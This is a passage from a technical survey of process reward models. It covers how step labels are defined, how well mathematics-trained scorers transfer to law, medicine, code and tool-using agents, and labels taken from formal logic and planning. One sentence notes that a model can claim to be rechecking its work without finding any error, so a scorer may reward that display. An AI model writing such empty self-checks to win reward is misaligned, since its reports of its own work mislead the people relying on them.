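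The scores also worked as rewards. A policy trained on them without an answer key reached 77.8% on the same test, compared with 76.2% for one trained by checking answers and 71.6% for one trained on an ordinary PRM.

The weakness is that S can only fall. Strictly, step 3 of the first bridge solution is not a wrong state, since the solution recovers. But many datasets record only the first mistake, and a borrower who treats that mistake as the wrong state teaches the model that recovery is impossible. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address this by predicting two probabilities per step: α, that the step breaks valid reasoning, and β, that it repairs broken reasoning. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

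pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ.

Suppose p is 1 before step 3 and α is 0.9 at that step, so p drops to 0.1. If step 4 changes nothing and step 5 has β = 0.95 and α = 0, p recovers to 0.955, whereas S would stay at 0.1 or below. Gan and colleagues report average gains of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning over a leading open PRM. Their human labels came from PRM800K, whose annotators mostly stopped at the first error, so the model had to learn about repairs largely from final answers.

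### Differences in form

Labels with the same meaning can still differ in form, for example in where each step begins and ends. The solutions in PRM800K have one step per line. Yang and colleagues found that splitting longer reasoning at blank lines broke up connected ideas and produced too many steps, so they trained a model to write solutions in larger units. Zheng and colleagues describe another method, AdaptiveStep, which sets the boundaries according to the model's confidence. These choices alter the labels. Splitting step 3 of the bridge solution in two would produce a valid step about the birth year and an invalid step with the subtraction.

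Datasets also treat the steps after an error differently. The PRM800K annotators usually stopped there. For one benchmark, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts every later step as incorrect. Yang and colleagues judge each later step by whether it builds on the error or escapes from it. The bridge solution would get three different sets of labels:

| Convention | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
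|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Incorrect | No label | No label | No label |
| All later steps inherit the error | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Yang and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |

The difference matters because current models often correct themselves. Yang and colleagues gave three open PRMs solutions that all ended in the right answer. The PRMs accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions without mistakes, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of the solutions with a mistake that was later corrected. Whether that drop is a fault depends on the target task. A tutor may want to flag the corrected mistake, while a developer who needs right answers wants to keep the solution.

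Value labels have the opposite problem, because a mistake the model usually corrects can keep a high V. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) deals with this by having a language model read the continuation and mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix it.

Redundant steps are harder to classify. According to the labelling instructions in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step is all of that and also moves towards the solution. PRM800K labels therefore mix validity with progress. The main text instead describes neutral steps as misleading or unhelpful, so a borrower needs to read the instructions as well. How neutral steps were counted made little difference in the paper's own tests. With step scores multiplied together, accuracy was 78.2% when neutral counted as positive and 77.4%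 when it counted as negative. It could matter much more in a target task where models pad their answers. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) separates validity from progress by first predicting what kinds of error a step contains and then using that prediction to score the step.

Even experts may disagree about which steps are redundant. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a science dataset containing the statement that a part of something is present in that thing. One group of annotators marked the statement as a necessary step and another did not.

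Finally, target solutions may be longer than source solutions, which affects how step scores should be combined. If a developer multiplies them, a solution with 20 steps at 0.98 scores 0.67 and one with five steps at 0.95 scores 0.77, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps is less certain. A rule that worked on short source solutions may therefore penalise long target solutions merely for having more steps. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead would rank the longer one higher in this example.

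### When a sound step rests on the wrong document

Question answering with retrieval has most of these problems. The model alternates between reasoning and searching a document collection, so a step can be logically sound but rely on a document about something else. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) reports a real case like that of the two Ida Vosses. A model looking for Vernon Sewell used information about John Sewell and answered wrongly.

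Kim and colleagues wrote new labelling rules for this task. A step is labelled bad unless it makes a verifiable contribution. Restating the question is bad, and so is making a claim that the retrieved documents do not support, even if the claim is true. A search is good if it is specific and finds relevant documents, or if it tries something new after a failure. The labeller also judges every step after an error, because the solution can recover through a better search. Step 1 of the bridge solution would be bad under these rules, although PRM800K annotators could have called it neutral.

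The team had a language model apply these rules to 109,664 steps and trained a PRM on the results. They then compared it with two existing scorers: a mathematics PRM and VersaPRM, which Zeng and colleagues had trained on many subjects. Each scorer ranked up to 128 solutions to each of 500 questions from three datasets. When it simply picked the top solution, both existing scorers got worse as the number of candidates grew, and often did worse than majority voting. More candidates gave them more chances to pick a plausible answer without evidence behind it. Weighted voting gave these F1 scores:

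| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 43.9 | 54.6 | 49.2 |
| VersaPRM | 43.4 | 53.9 | 49.5 |
| Retrieval PRM | 46.5 | 59.5 | 50.8 |

The new meaning of the labels is only one possible reason for the gains. The retrieval PRM's training data also included search-based solutions, some of them to questions from HotpotQA, the dataset where its lead was largest. But it also improved results on the other two datasets, which were not in its training data.

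Kim and colleagues next used the PRM to choose training examples for a policy. Of the policy's correct answers, 26.8% had a flawed intermediate step, compared with 40.3% when they chose examples by final answer alone. The same language model and rules that had produced the PRM's training labels also identified these flaws, so the figures are stronger evidence that the policy learned the rules than that the rules are right. Whether accuracy improved also depended on the weight given to the PRM's verdict. Exact-match accuracy was 32.7% without the PRM, 34.5% at a weight of 0.3, 31.4% at 0.5 and 33.4% at 1.0.

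A second language model checked 500 of the labels under the same rules. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 on answers and 0.52 on searches. On the 50 reasoning steps it was 0.12, barely above chance. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of deciding whether a thought adds useful information. Reasoning steps were rare in their data, but anyone whose target task consists mostly of such steps should not rely on these labels.

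### Writing the mapping

A borrower can turn these comparisons into a written mapping before training anything:

1. Define a good step in the source and in the target, using the labelling instructions and a few labelled examples. Record what the labeller could see, such as the documents or the right answer.
2. Make the steps the same size. When joining several source steps, call the result valid only if every part is valid, take V from the last part and add up the progress. When splitting a step, a "valid" label applies to every part, but an "invalid" label does not show which part failed, so leave the parts unlabelled.
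3. Write a rule for every source label, including neutral labels and steps after an error. Allow "no label" as a result.
4. Choose an aggregation rule that suits the new labels and the length of the target solutions.
5. Apply the mapping by hand to some awkward target solutions, including one with a useless step and one with a corrected mistake.

Some conversions are exact, such as subtracting successive values to get progress. Others are approximations. For example, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) decides whether a step is correct from how much the score changes across it, using a cut-off tuned on school mathematics. On the bridge solution, a cut-off at zero would correctly reject step 3 but also reject step 4, which is valid.

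Sometimes no mapping exists. This is clearest when two steps need different labels in the target but would get the same label in the source. For example, a labeller who sees only the reasoning cannot tell whether a birth year is the architect's or the painter's, and no rule applied afterwards can recover that distinction. A mapping is also missing when the target contains kinds of step that the source never labelled, such as searches or repairs. In both cases, the borrowed labels may still cover part of the job, such as checking arithmetic, but the developer has to collect new labels for the rest. If people who know the target task cannot agree on what a good step is, they need a clearer definition before they borrow or collect any labels.

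## Moving human step labels from mathematics to other subjects

A scorer that recognises good steps in one subject may miss them in another, even when the definition of a good step is the same. A valid step in algebra and a valid step in contract law both follow from what came before, but checking them takes different knowledge. Most human step labels cover mathematics, so developers in other fields need to know how well a scorer trained on those labels will work in theirs.

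### An early test on science exams

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues tried their scorers on questions from recent American exams. Three were AP exams, which test university-level courses taught in high school, and the others were the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. The exams appeared after the team had compiled the model's training data, so the model could not have memorised the questions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

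| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The PRM did best on every exam, while the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. This suggests that step labels carried over better than answer labels. But more than half of the questions were mathematics, and the PRM beat majority voting by about five questions in chemistry and two in physics. AP chemistry and physics also involve a lot of calculation. Lightman and colleagues described the change of subject as modest and said that nobody knew how far their results would extend beyond mathematics.

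### Fourteen subjects

Zeng and colleagues ran a much wider test. They took 150 questions in each of 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a collection of university-level multiple-choice questions, and dropped 41 duplicates. A small general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the solutions. For the results below, each scorer weighted the votes of 16 solutions per question by the lowest step score in each solution.

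The table compares three scorers. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was the best open mathematics PRM in the test and builds on a model specialised in mathematics. Zeng and colleagues made LlamaPRM800K by training the Llama model on PRM800K alone, so it better isolates the effect of human labels. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K after further training on step labels from all 14 subjects. The last three columns show gains over majority voting in percentage points.

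| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Engineering | 51.67% | +1.46 | +0.60 | +3.60 |
| Computer science | 55.80% | +0.33 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
| Business | 61.34% | +1.68 | +1.28 | +3.16 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | +0.67 | +0.27 | +2.93 |
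| Other | 55.53% | +0.54 | +1.54 | +3.47 |
| Economics | 62.00% | +0.53 | +0.40 | +2.27 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Health | 63.36% | +0.14 | +1.14 | +2.14 |
| Average of the last nine | 56.69% | +0.40 | +0.86 | +3.31 |

The Qwen scorer gained 4.80 points in mathematics and 2.00 in chemistry, but only 0.35 in law, 0.20 in history and 0.34 in philosophy. One question in 150 is worth 0.67 points, so the last three gains are each worth less than one question. The average gain over nine subjects is more reliable, but it is below one point for both mathematics scorers.

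Weighted voting also makes an uninformative scorer look better than it is, because weights unrelated to correctness roughly cancel out and leave the result close to majority voting. When Zeng and colleagues used best-of-N, which relies more on the scorer, the open mathematics PRMs did not beat majority voting in any subject outside mathematics, even physics and chemistry.

Human labels transferred slightly better to other subjects than automatic ones. LlamaPRM800K, which was trained on human labels, gained 3.00 points in mathematics and 0.86 in the nine subjects furthest from it. RLHFlow-Deepseek, which started from the same Llama model but was trained on labels from continuation sampling on mathematics problems, gained 1.67 and 0.33. The two training sets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

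A subject's name is a poor guide to whether a mathematics scorer will help. Zeng and colleagues classed computer science as close to mathematics and business as far from it, yet both scorers in the table gained more in business. Perhaps the business questions required more calculation.

### What labels from the other subjects added

VersaPRM's extra training used about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions, with step labels from a larger language model. The test used different questions from the same collection, and the same model wrote the solutions for both training and testing. VersaPRM could therefore have improved just by adapting to the format.

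Zeng and colleagues checked this by training two more scorers on equal amounts of the new data, one on only mathematics questions and the other on a random mix of subjects. Both had the same chance to learn the format, but the scorer trained on the mix did better outside mathematics. It also did slightly better in mathematics, despite being trained on far fewer mathematics questions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that what it learned from other subjects helped. Alternatively, both scorers may have already learned most of what they could about mathematics from PRM800K, so more mathematics questions added little.

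Zeng and colleagues also varied the starting model. Training plain Llama on the new data, without PRM800K, gave about the same accuracy as VersaPRM outside mathematics but lower accuracy in mathematics. The human mathematics labels therefore added little in subjects like law once the scorer had labels from those subjects. Starting from a PRM built on Qwen's mathematics model gave worse results, which they attribute to that model's weaker general knowledge. A developer who wants a scorer for law should focus more on choosing a base model with broad knowledge than on including PRM800K.

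VersaPRM also beat the mathematics scorers when the much larger Llama-3.1-70B wrote the solutions. On law questions, it slightly improved the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from early 2025. These gains may not require step labels. On the same 14-subject data, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports that a scorer trained only on final answers was almost as good at finding the first error in a solution as one trained on step labels, with an F1 of 46.0 against 49.5.

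### Mathematics scorers and computer code

Results for code are much more favourable. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming problems, both starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B. The mathematics data combined PRM800K with automatically labelled solutions, and they kept only steps on which several language models agreed about the error's location. For the programming data, language models wrote and labelled the reasoning.

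Each PRM then picked the best of several programs written by three different models. The team tested the chosen programs on four sets of programming problems. Averaging the published results over the four sets gives:

| Model writing the programs | Majority voting | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
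| QwQ-32B | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM scored higher in eight of the twelve individual comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in two. With best-of-N, it also beat majority voting on average, whereas best-of-N was unsuccessful outside mathematics with the mathematics PRMs that Zeng and colleagues tested.

Code labels made with equal care might still work better for code than mathematics labels do. The mathematics PRM learned partly from human judgments, while the code PRM learned entirely from a language model's, so a difference in label quality could have hidden any benefit of training on code. The scorers also had 72 billion parameters, about nine times as many as LlamaPRM800K. A model that large may already have enough programming knowledge to apply what it learned about errors in mathematics to code.

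### Why code but not law

LlamaPRM800K gained 0.60 points in computer science in Zeng and colleagues' test, less than in law, so a subject's closeness to mathematics can't be the whole explanation. The computer science questions were multiple-choice, and many of them may depend on recalling a fact. Writing a program is more like working through a calculation, because each line has a precise meaning and later lines depend on exact earlier results. A task's closeness to mathematics may therefore depend more on the form of its steps than on its subject.

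Experiments on the contents of a step support this. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, split each step of a mathematics solution into a plan in prose and the calculation that carried it out. They then trained scorers that saw different parts. At every step a Llama model proposed five continuations, the scorer picked one, and the solution went on from there. With scorers built on DeepSeekMath-7B, the final answers were right this often on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH):

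| What the scorer saw | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All prose and calculations so far | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| All calculations so far, no prose | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| The latest calculation only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| Everything so far plus the next plan, before its calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing the prose made no statistically significant difference, but removing the earlier calculations worsened performance, so the scorer was checking whether the calculations fitted together as well as whether each was right. The scorer that had to judge a plan barely helped, though a version built on another model, Qwen2-7B, gained 3.3 points on GSM8K.

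A scorer that relies on calculations in this way should work in physics and may work on code, but a philosophy answer contains little it can use. The results so far fit this pattern, with two reservations. Ma and colleagues trained on automatic comparisons between steps, so a scorer trained on PRM800K might make more use of prose. Their plan-judging scorer also had a harder task than the others, because it had to judge each plan before the calculation was done and could not catch arithmetic mistakes. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that scorers cannot judge prose.

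Chen and colleagues looked for shared patterns more directly. For each response s they computed a value for every weight θᵢ of a reference model F,

Aᵢ(s) = |θᵢ × ∂F(θ, s)/∂θᵢ|,

which is large when a small proportional change in that weight would change the model's output a lot. Two responses count as similar if they depend on the same weights. Responses to mathematics and code problems had a similarity of 26.75 overall. This rose to 30.95 between the mathematics responses and the code responses that the PRMs had selected. When only one of the two groups consisted of selected responses, the figure was 29.07 or 29.42.

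Chen and colleagues conclude that the PRMs favor similar reasoning patterns in both fields. In one of their examples, responses that stop to rethink get higher scores. That could be a useful habit or a superficial one, since a model can write that it is rechecking its work without finding any error. The similarity figures cannot settle this, because PRMs tend to select correct responses, which may resemble one another regardless of what the PRMs reward. Comparing the selected responses with others that an answer key had confirmed as correct would help show whether the similarity comes from the PRMs' scoring or from correctness alone.

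Missing knowledge clearly matters too, since the Qwen mathematics model was a poor starting point for VersaPRM. But LlamaPRM800K and VersaPRM come from the same Llama model, and VersaPRM's extra training included at most 500 questions per subject. That is far too few to teach much law, yet the gain in law rose from 0.97 to 7.93 points. Llama had probably already learned a good deal of relevant law, and training on mathematics alone had not taught the scorer to use it.

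### Judging how each step follows from the last

If subject knowledge is the obstacle, a scorer could concentrate on something that all subjects share. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPRM*, train a scorer to judge coherence, meaning whether a step makes sense given the one before it. Instead of the whole solution so far, ContextPRM reads only the question, the previous step and the step it is judging:

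score of step t = ContextPRM(q, sₜ₋₁, sₜ).

For the first step, the question serves as the previous step. A solution with six steps therefore becomes six training examples, each with its own label.

The team started from LlamaPRM800K and reused VersaPRM's training solutions, but had GPT-4o-mini label them again. Under the new rules, a step is incorrect if it contains a factual or calculation error, misunderstands the problem, commits a logical fallacy or leads away from the solution. Every step after the first incorrect one also counts as incorrect. GPT-4o-mini found an error in 25% of the solutions that VersaPRM's labels had marked as fully correct. It placed the first error earlier in 57% of the solutions already marked as flawed. A stricter labeller will always find more errors, so these changes alone don't show that the new labels are better.

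On the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, ContextPRM improved on majority voting by 6.5%, compared with 2.2% for VersaPRM and 0.5% for the mathematics PRMs. With best-of-N, ContextPRM's improvement in these subjects was 6.3%. Zeng and colleagues had measured a larger gain for VersaPRM, 3.31 points with 16 solutions per question, and *ContextPRM* elsewhere gives VersaPRM's average improvement as 2.7%, but both figures are lower than ContextPRM's.

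Outside mathematics, the new labels alone improved on VersaPRM by 0.84% and the shorter input alone by 1.07%, but together they improved on it by 4.3%. This is probably because a label about the connection between two steps is easier to learn from when the scorer's input contains only those two steps.

In mathematics, the full method was 2.2% less accurate than VersaPRM. This may be because ContextPRM is not given any calculation more than one step back, and Ma and colleagues' scorers did worse without the earlier calculations. The same limit could cause trouble in other subjects. Suppose the second step of a contract-law answer establishes that an agreement was never written down, and the seventh relies on its written terms. ContextPRM could not detect the contradiction unless the question or the sixth step mentioned that the agreement was unwritten.

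The team also trained scorers on one subject each. Training on psychology alone gave an average improvement of 3.6%, more than VersaPRM's 2.7% from all 14 subjects. Philosophy gave 3.4% and health 2.9%, but physics gave only 1.7% and history 1.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that subjects heavy in logic transfer better than subjects heavy in facts. Health fits this explanation poorly, because its questions depend so much on medical facts. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a scorer already trained on PRM800K has more to gain from unfamiliar kinds of reasoning than from further calculation.

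### When a false fact is used coherently

A solution can be perfectly coherent and wrong from its first line. One question in the paper asks which vitamin the body needs for beta-oxidation, the process that breaks down fatty acids. The answer is riboflavin. One solution instead reasons as follows:

| Step, in short | ContextPRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beta-oxidation breaks fatty acids down for energy. | 1.00 | 1.00 |
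| 2. Enzymes involved in it need biotin. | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 3. So biotin is essential for it. | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4. The answer is biotin. | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Step 2 fits logically after step 1 but is false, so ContextPRM must have used knowledge about vitamins to detect the error. Its training encouraged this because the labels still count factual errors as bad. Some of ContextPRM's advantage therefore comes from checking facts, although the paper emphasizes logical flow.

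Step 3 is false but gets full marks because it follows from step 2. The minimum score is still 0.01 because of step 2, although the average is 0.59. But if the scorer had lacked the relevant facts about biotin, step 3's score would not have revealed a problem.

In other examples from the paper, the scorer lacks the knowledge it needs. In one, three friends fight with a sports fan, and one of them hits him with a bottle. The fan doesn't know which one did it and wants damages from the man who punched him first. The fan can win because the three men acted together, but a solution argues that he must lose because he cannot prove who held the bottle. ContextPRM scored the step with this mistaken legal premise 0.98, the conclusion drawn from it 0.49 and the final answer 0.11. VersaPRM scored all three at least 0.89.

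In that case ContextPRM gave the wrong answer a low score but would have pointed a reader to the wrong step. The same happened with a psychology solution that began with a false claim about a method for rating employees. ContextPRM gave the claim 0.99 and scored the next two steps lower. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples because ContextPRM found an error late, so they cannot show how often it misses a false premise altogether.

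### Medicine and tool use

Medicine is a hard test because a step can be wrong by leaving something out. A doctor who recommends a drug without checking for allergies has made an error even if every sentence is true. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors using 6,500 medical questions. Language models inserted 14 types of error into correct solutions, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. PRMs trained on mathematics missed most of the clinical errors.

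Transfer from medicine to mathematics worked much better. A PRM trained only on medical solutions beat six of nine PRMs trained on mathematics on each of two established tests of mathematical error detection. One reason may be that the medical errors included contradictions, circular arguments and wrong numbers, which also occur in mathematics, while mathematics has no equivalent of a missed allergy check. The medical PRM also started from Qwen3-8B, a general model that may already have been good at mathematics, so the medical labels may not fully explain the result.

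Even with labels from the right subject, the medical PRM missed nearly half of the errors in which a solution skipped a necessary earlier step, and about a third of those in which it omitted a safety check. Including examples of these errors in training raised the share it caught by 7.4 and 20.2 percentage points, respectively. A developer borrowing labels for a field like medicine should therefore list the errors that matter there and check that the borrowed labels include examples of each.

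Mathematics scorers have done worst at judging agents, models that act through tools such as databases and file systems. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collected 984 situations in which an agent must choose between a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Guessing would get 50%. Three mathematics scorers averaged 50.8%, 50.9% and 52.8%, while GPT-5 got 74.4%.

These averages hide strong preferences. On the test's four collections of tasks, the Qwen mathematics scorer got 29.7%, 69.4%, 36.9% and 67.0%. Random guessing would have stayed much closer to 50% on each. The scorer was evidently responding to some feature that was more common in correct actions in two collections and in incorrect actions in the other two.

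Such a scorer would need to know the rules of the agent's tools, which mathematics labels never cover. For example, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The agent names the right files and the right folder, but the copying tool works only on files in the current folder, so the agent should have changed folders first. General models also struggle to judge such steps. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, found that GPT-5-Mini judged ordinary steps in scientific solutions almost as well as their specialised scorer, but did much worse on steps that called a tool. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compared 20 language models with human labels of agents' steps and found that the models could be too ready to approve a step and had trouble recognising neutral ones.

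Labels for one set of tools do not always carry over to another. Li and colleagues trained scorers on two of their four collections and tested them on the other two. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.9% on the two unfamiliar collections. Teaching it to output the correct choice lowered the average to 51.6%, and teaching it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning before choosing lowered the average to 56.0%. Reinforcement learning, which let the model reason in its own way and rewarded correct choices, raised the average to 79.0%. The mathematics scorers that Zeng and colleagues tested all learned by the first method or a similar one, so some of their trouble outside mathematics may come from the training method rather than the labels.

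Li and colleagues used different scorers to choose among eight attempts by an agent on two of the collections. Scorers that had fallen below 50% on this test often made the results worse than using no scorer. Two of the three mathematics scorers had been below 50% on both collections.

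## Taking exact step labels from logic, theorem proving and planning

Human step labels cover a narrow subject, and the annotators who write them make mistakes and disagree with each other. A program that checks formal proofs avoids these mistakes and disagreements. If a problem is written in a formal language, with fixed symbols and exact rules, the program can decide whether each step follows, and it can label a million steps. But lawyers and doctors don't work in formal languages, so a scorer trained only on symbols, or on stiff sentences translated from symbols, must apply what it learned to ordinary prose.

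### How a program checks one step

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe FoVer in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solve formal problems, ran a checker on every step, and trained PRMs on the results.

One of their examples gives three facts: A → B (if A is true, so is B), B → C, and A. The question is whether C follows. Suppose a model answers:

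1. From A → B and A, conclude B.
2. From B and A → B, conclude C.

The solver Z3 checks a step by testing whether the facts the step cites can all be true while its conclusion is false. Step 1 is correct because A → B and A cannot both be true while B is false. Step 2 is incorrect because its cited facts, B and A → B, are both true when A and B are true and C is false. C does follow from the original facts, so the model reached the right answer despite citing the wrong rule.

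The second kind of problem starts from school arithmetic word problems. Qwen turned them into formal theorems, each stating that a given answer was right, and then wrote proofs for the proof checker Isabelle. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so to check every step, the team ran it once per step, each time marking all the other steps with "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof.

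Both checkers thus judge each step separately and take earlier results as given. They can miss errors that span several steps, such as an assumption that a proof makes but never justifies, so the team left out proofs by contradiction. The dataset, FoVer-40K, has 20,000 logic steps and 20,000 proof steps, and half of each are incorrect.

### What FoVer gained on ordinary reasoning

Kamoi and colleagues tested their PRMs on 12 sets of questions in ordinary language. For each question, the PRM chose one of seven solutions based on each solution's lowest step score. The baseline was the same model with instructions to judge steps but no extra training. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

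| Kind of question | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (2 sets) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics (4 sets) | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Whether one text implies another (2 sets) | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| University subjects without mathematics (1 set) | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Time, object tracking and word sorting (3 sets) | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

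Most of these gains are small. Scores on logic and mathematics improved by only 1.4 to 2.4 points, even though these subjects are closest to the training data. Scores rose in 19 of the 24 comparisons and fell in five, but only five of the rises were statistically significant, all with Llama. A newer model, Qwen 3 4B, improved even less. Its average on five of the sets rose from 86.5% to 87.2%, and its score on school word problems fell.

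FoVer helped more with finding errors. On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with human error labels, the rate at which a PRM scored a correct step above an incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% with Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% with Qwen. Perhaps this did not lead to better answers because the PRMs had also become too strict. In one solution, a step harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44. The untrained model scored it 1.00 and the FoVer model 0.68. When solutions are judged by their lowest step score, one such score can cause a correct solution to be rejected.

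Formal labels at least compared well with labels from continuation sampling on mathematics. Among PRMs built on Llama, FoVer scored 80.0% on the last row of the table, compared with 77.2% for the better of two PRMs trained on continuation-sampling labels, though FoVer was behind on university subjects.

### Labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, take their labels from problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL author lists the facts that can describe a situation and the actions available, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. A problem adds a starting situation and a goal. If δ(s, a) is the situation that results from taking action a in situation s, a plan is a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ with

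sᵢ = δ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for every i, where s₀ is the start and sₙ meets the goal.

Each action counts as one reasoning step. Software tests whether the action is possible and then searches for the shortest plan from the new situation to the goal. The label is 0 if the action is impossible, 0.25 if it puts the goal out of reach, 0.5 if it forces the plan back through an earlier situation, 0.75 if it causes any other detour, and 1 if it is on a shortest plan.

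One of the paper's 11 planning domains involves stacking blocks. In this invented example, block C starts on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Situation | Proposed action | Result of the check | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on A, B on the table | Put A on B | Impossible, because C is on top of A | 0 |
| | Put B on C | Possible, but the next move must undo it | 0.5 |
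| | Put C on B | Possible, but the plan takes one move more | 0.75 |
| | Put C on the table | On the shortest plan | 1 |
| All three on the table | Put A on B | Possible, but the next move must undo it | 0.5 |
| | Put B on C | On the shortest plan | 1 |
| B on C, A on the table | Put A on B | Reaches the goal | 1 |

"Put A on B" gets three different labels depending on the earlier moves, so a scorer has to track those moves to judge it. The label 0.25 never occurs with blocks, because every move can be undone. It does occur in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a robot can push a box into a corner and never get it out.

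These labels are exact, but they combine validity and progress. A label of 0 means the step is invalid, and higher labels rank valid steps by progress. Anyone who needs only validity labels for the target task should treat every step labeled above 0 as correct.

Pisano and Navigli generated almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems and used templates to turn them into English. They then trained PRMs on each of two existing mathematics datasets, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, with and without an equal amount of planning data. Math-Shepherd gets its labels from continuation sampling. They also further trained a strong PRM released by Qwen's developers on planning data.

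They scored the PRMs by F1, the harmonic mean of how often a PRM found the first error in flawed solutions and how often it accepted correct ones. ProcessBench covers mathematics, and the figures for the second test, MR-Ben, cover biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

| Starting point | ProcessBench, without → with planning data | MR-Ben, without → with planning data |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, Qwen model | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
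| PRM800K, Qwen model | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| PRM800K, Llama model | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen's released PRM | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench, most of which comes from Math-Shepherd, the weakest starting point. The gain with human labels was two to three points, and the strongest PRM gained almost nothing in mathematics. Gains were larger outside mathematics, where the existing labels were less useful.

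These results look better than they are for two reasons. The mixed datasets were twice as large as the unmixed ones, and no PRM was trained on an equal amount of extra ordinary data for comparison. Some of the gain also came from flagging more steps in general. On medical questions, the Llama PRM trained on PRM800K found the first error in 14.0% of flawed solutions and accepted 84.4% of correct ones. Adding planning data raised the first figure to 24.9% but lowered the second to 61.9%.

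Planning data alone worked badly. A Qwen PRM trained only on it scored 18.4 on ProcessBench, against 60.6 with PRM800K, and accepted just 9.3% of the correct solutions to school word problems. Pisano and Navigli had expected that planning data would need to be combined with other data, because its template sentences don't read like natural reasoning.

### Errors planted in correct reasoning

FoVer has to wait for a model to make a mistake. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, plant one. Their procedure has five stages:

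1. Build a chain of logical steps and have a prover confirm each one.
2. Choose a step and replace it with an error that suits the rule it uses.
3. Check that the new step is a real error. Usually this means checking that its conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps.
4. Recompute the later steps as if the false conclusion were true.
5. Translate both chains into English, with the same names and background.

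The two chains match up to the error, and the flawed one continues without correcting it. In one pair, a rule requires that a character called London either grew up near the coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. Earlier steps show that London did not grow up near the coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The flawed chain concludes that London did not learn this either.

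Chi and Wang trained PRMs on up to 20,000 examples and had them choose among eight solutions on seven sets of reasoning questions. Compared with untrained scorers, the PRMs raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen. The Qwen PRM also beat majority voting, which averaged 54.0%. For Llama, the paper reports a majority-voting average of 57.4%, which is lower than the PRM's, but the seven scores it lists average 60.9%, which is higher.

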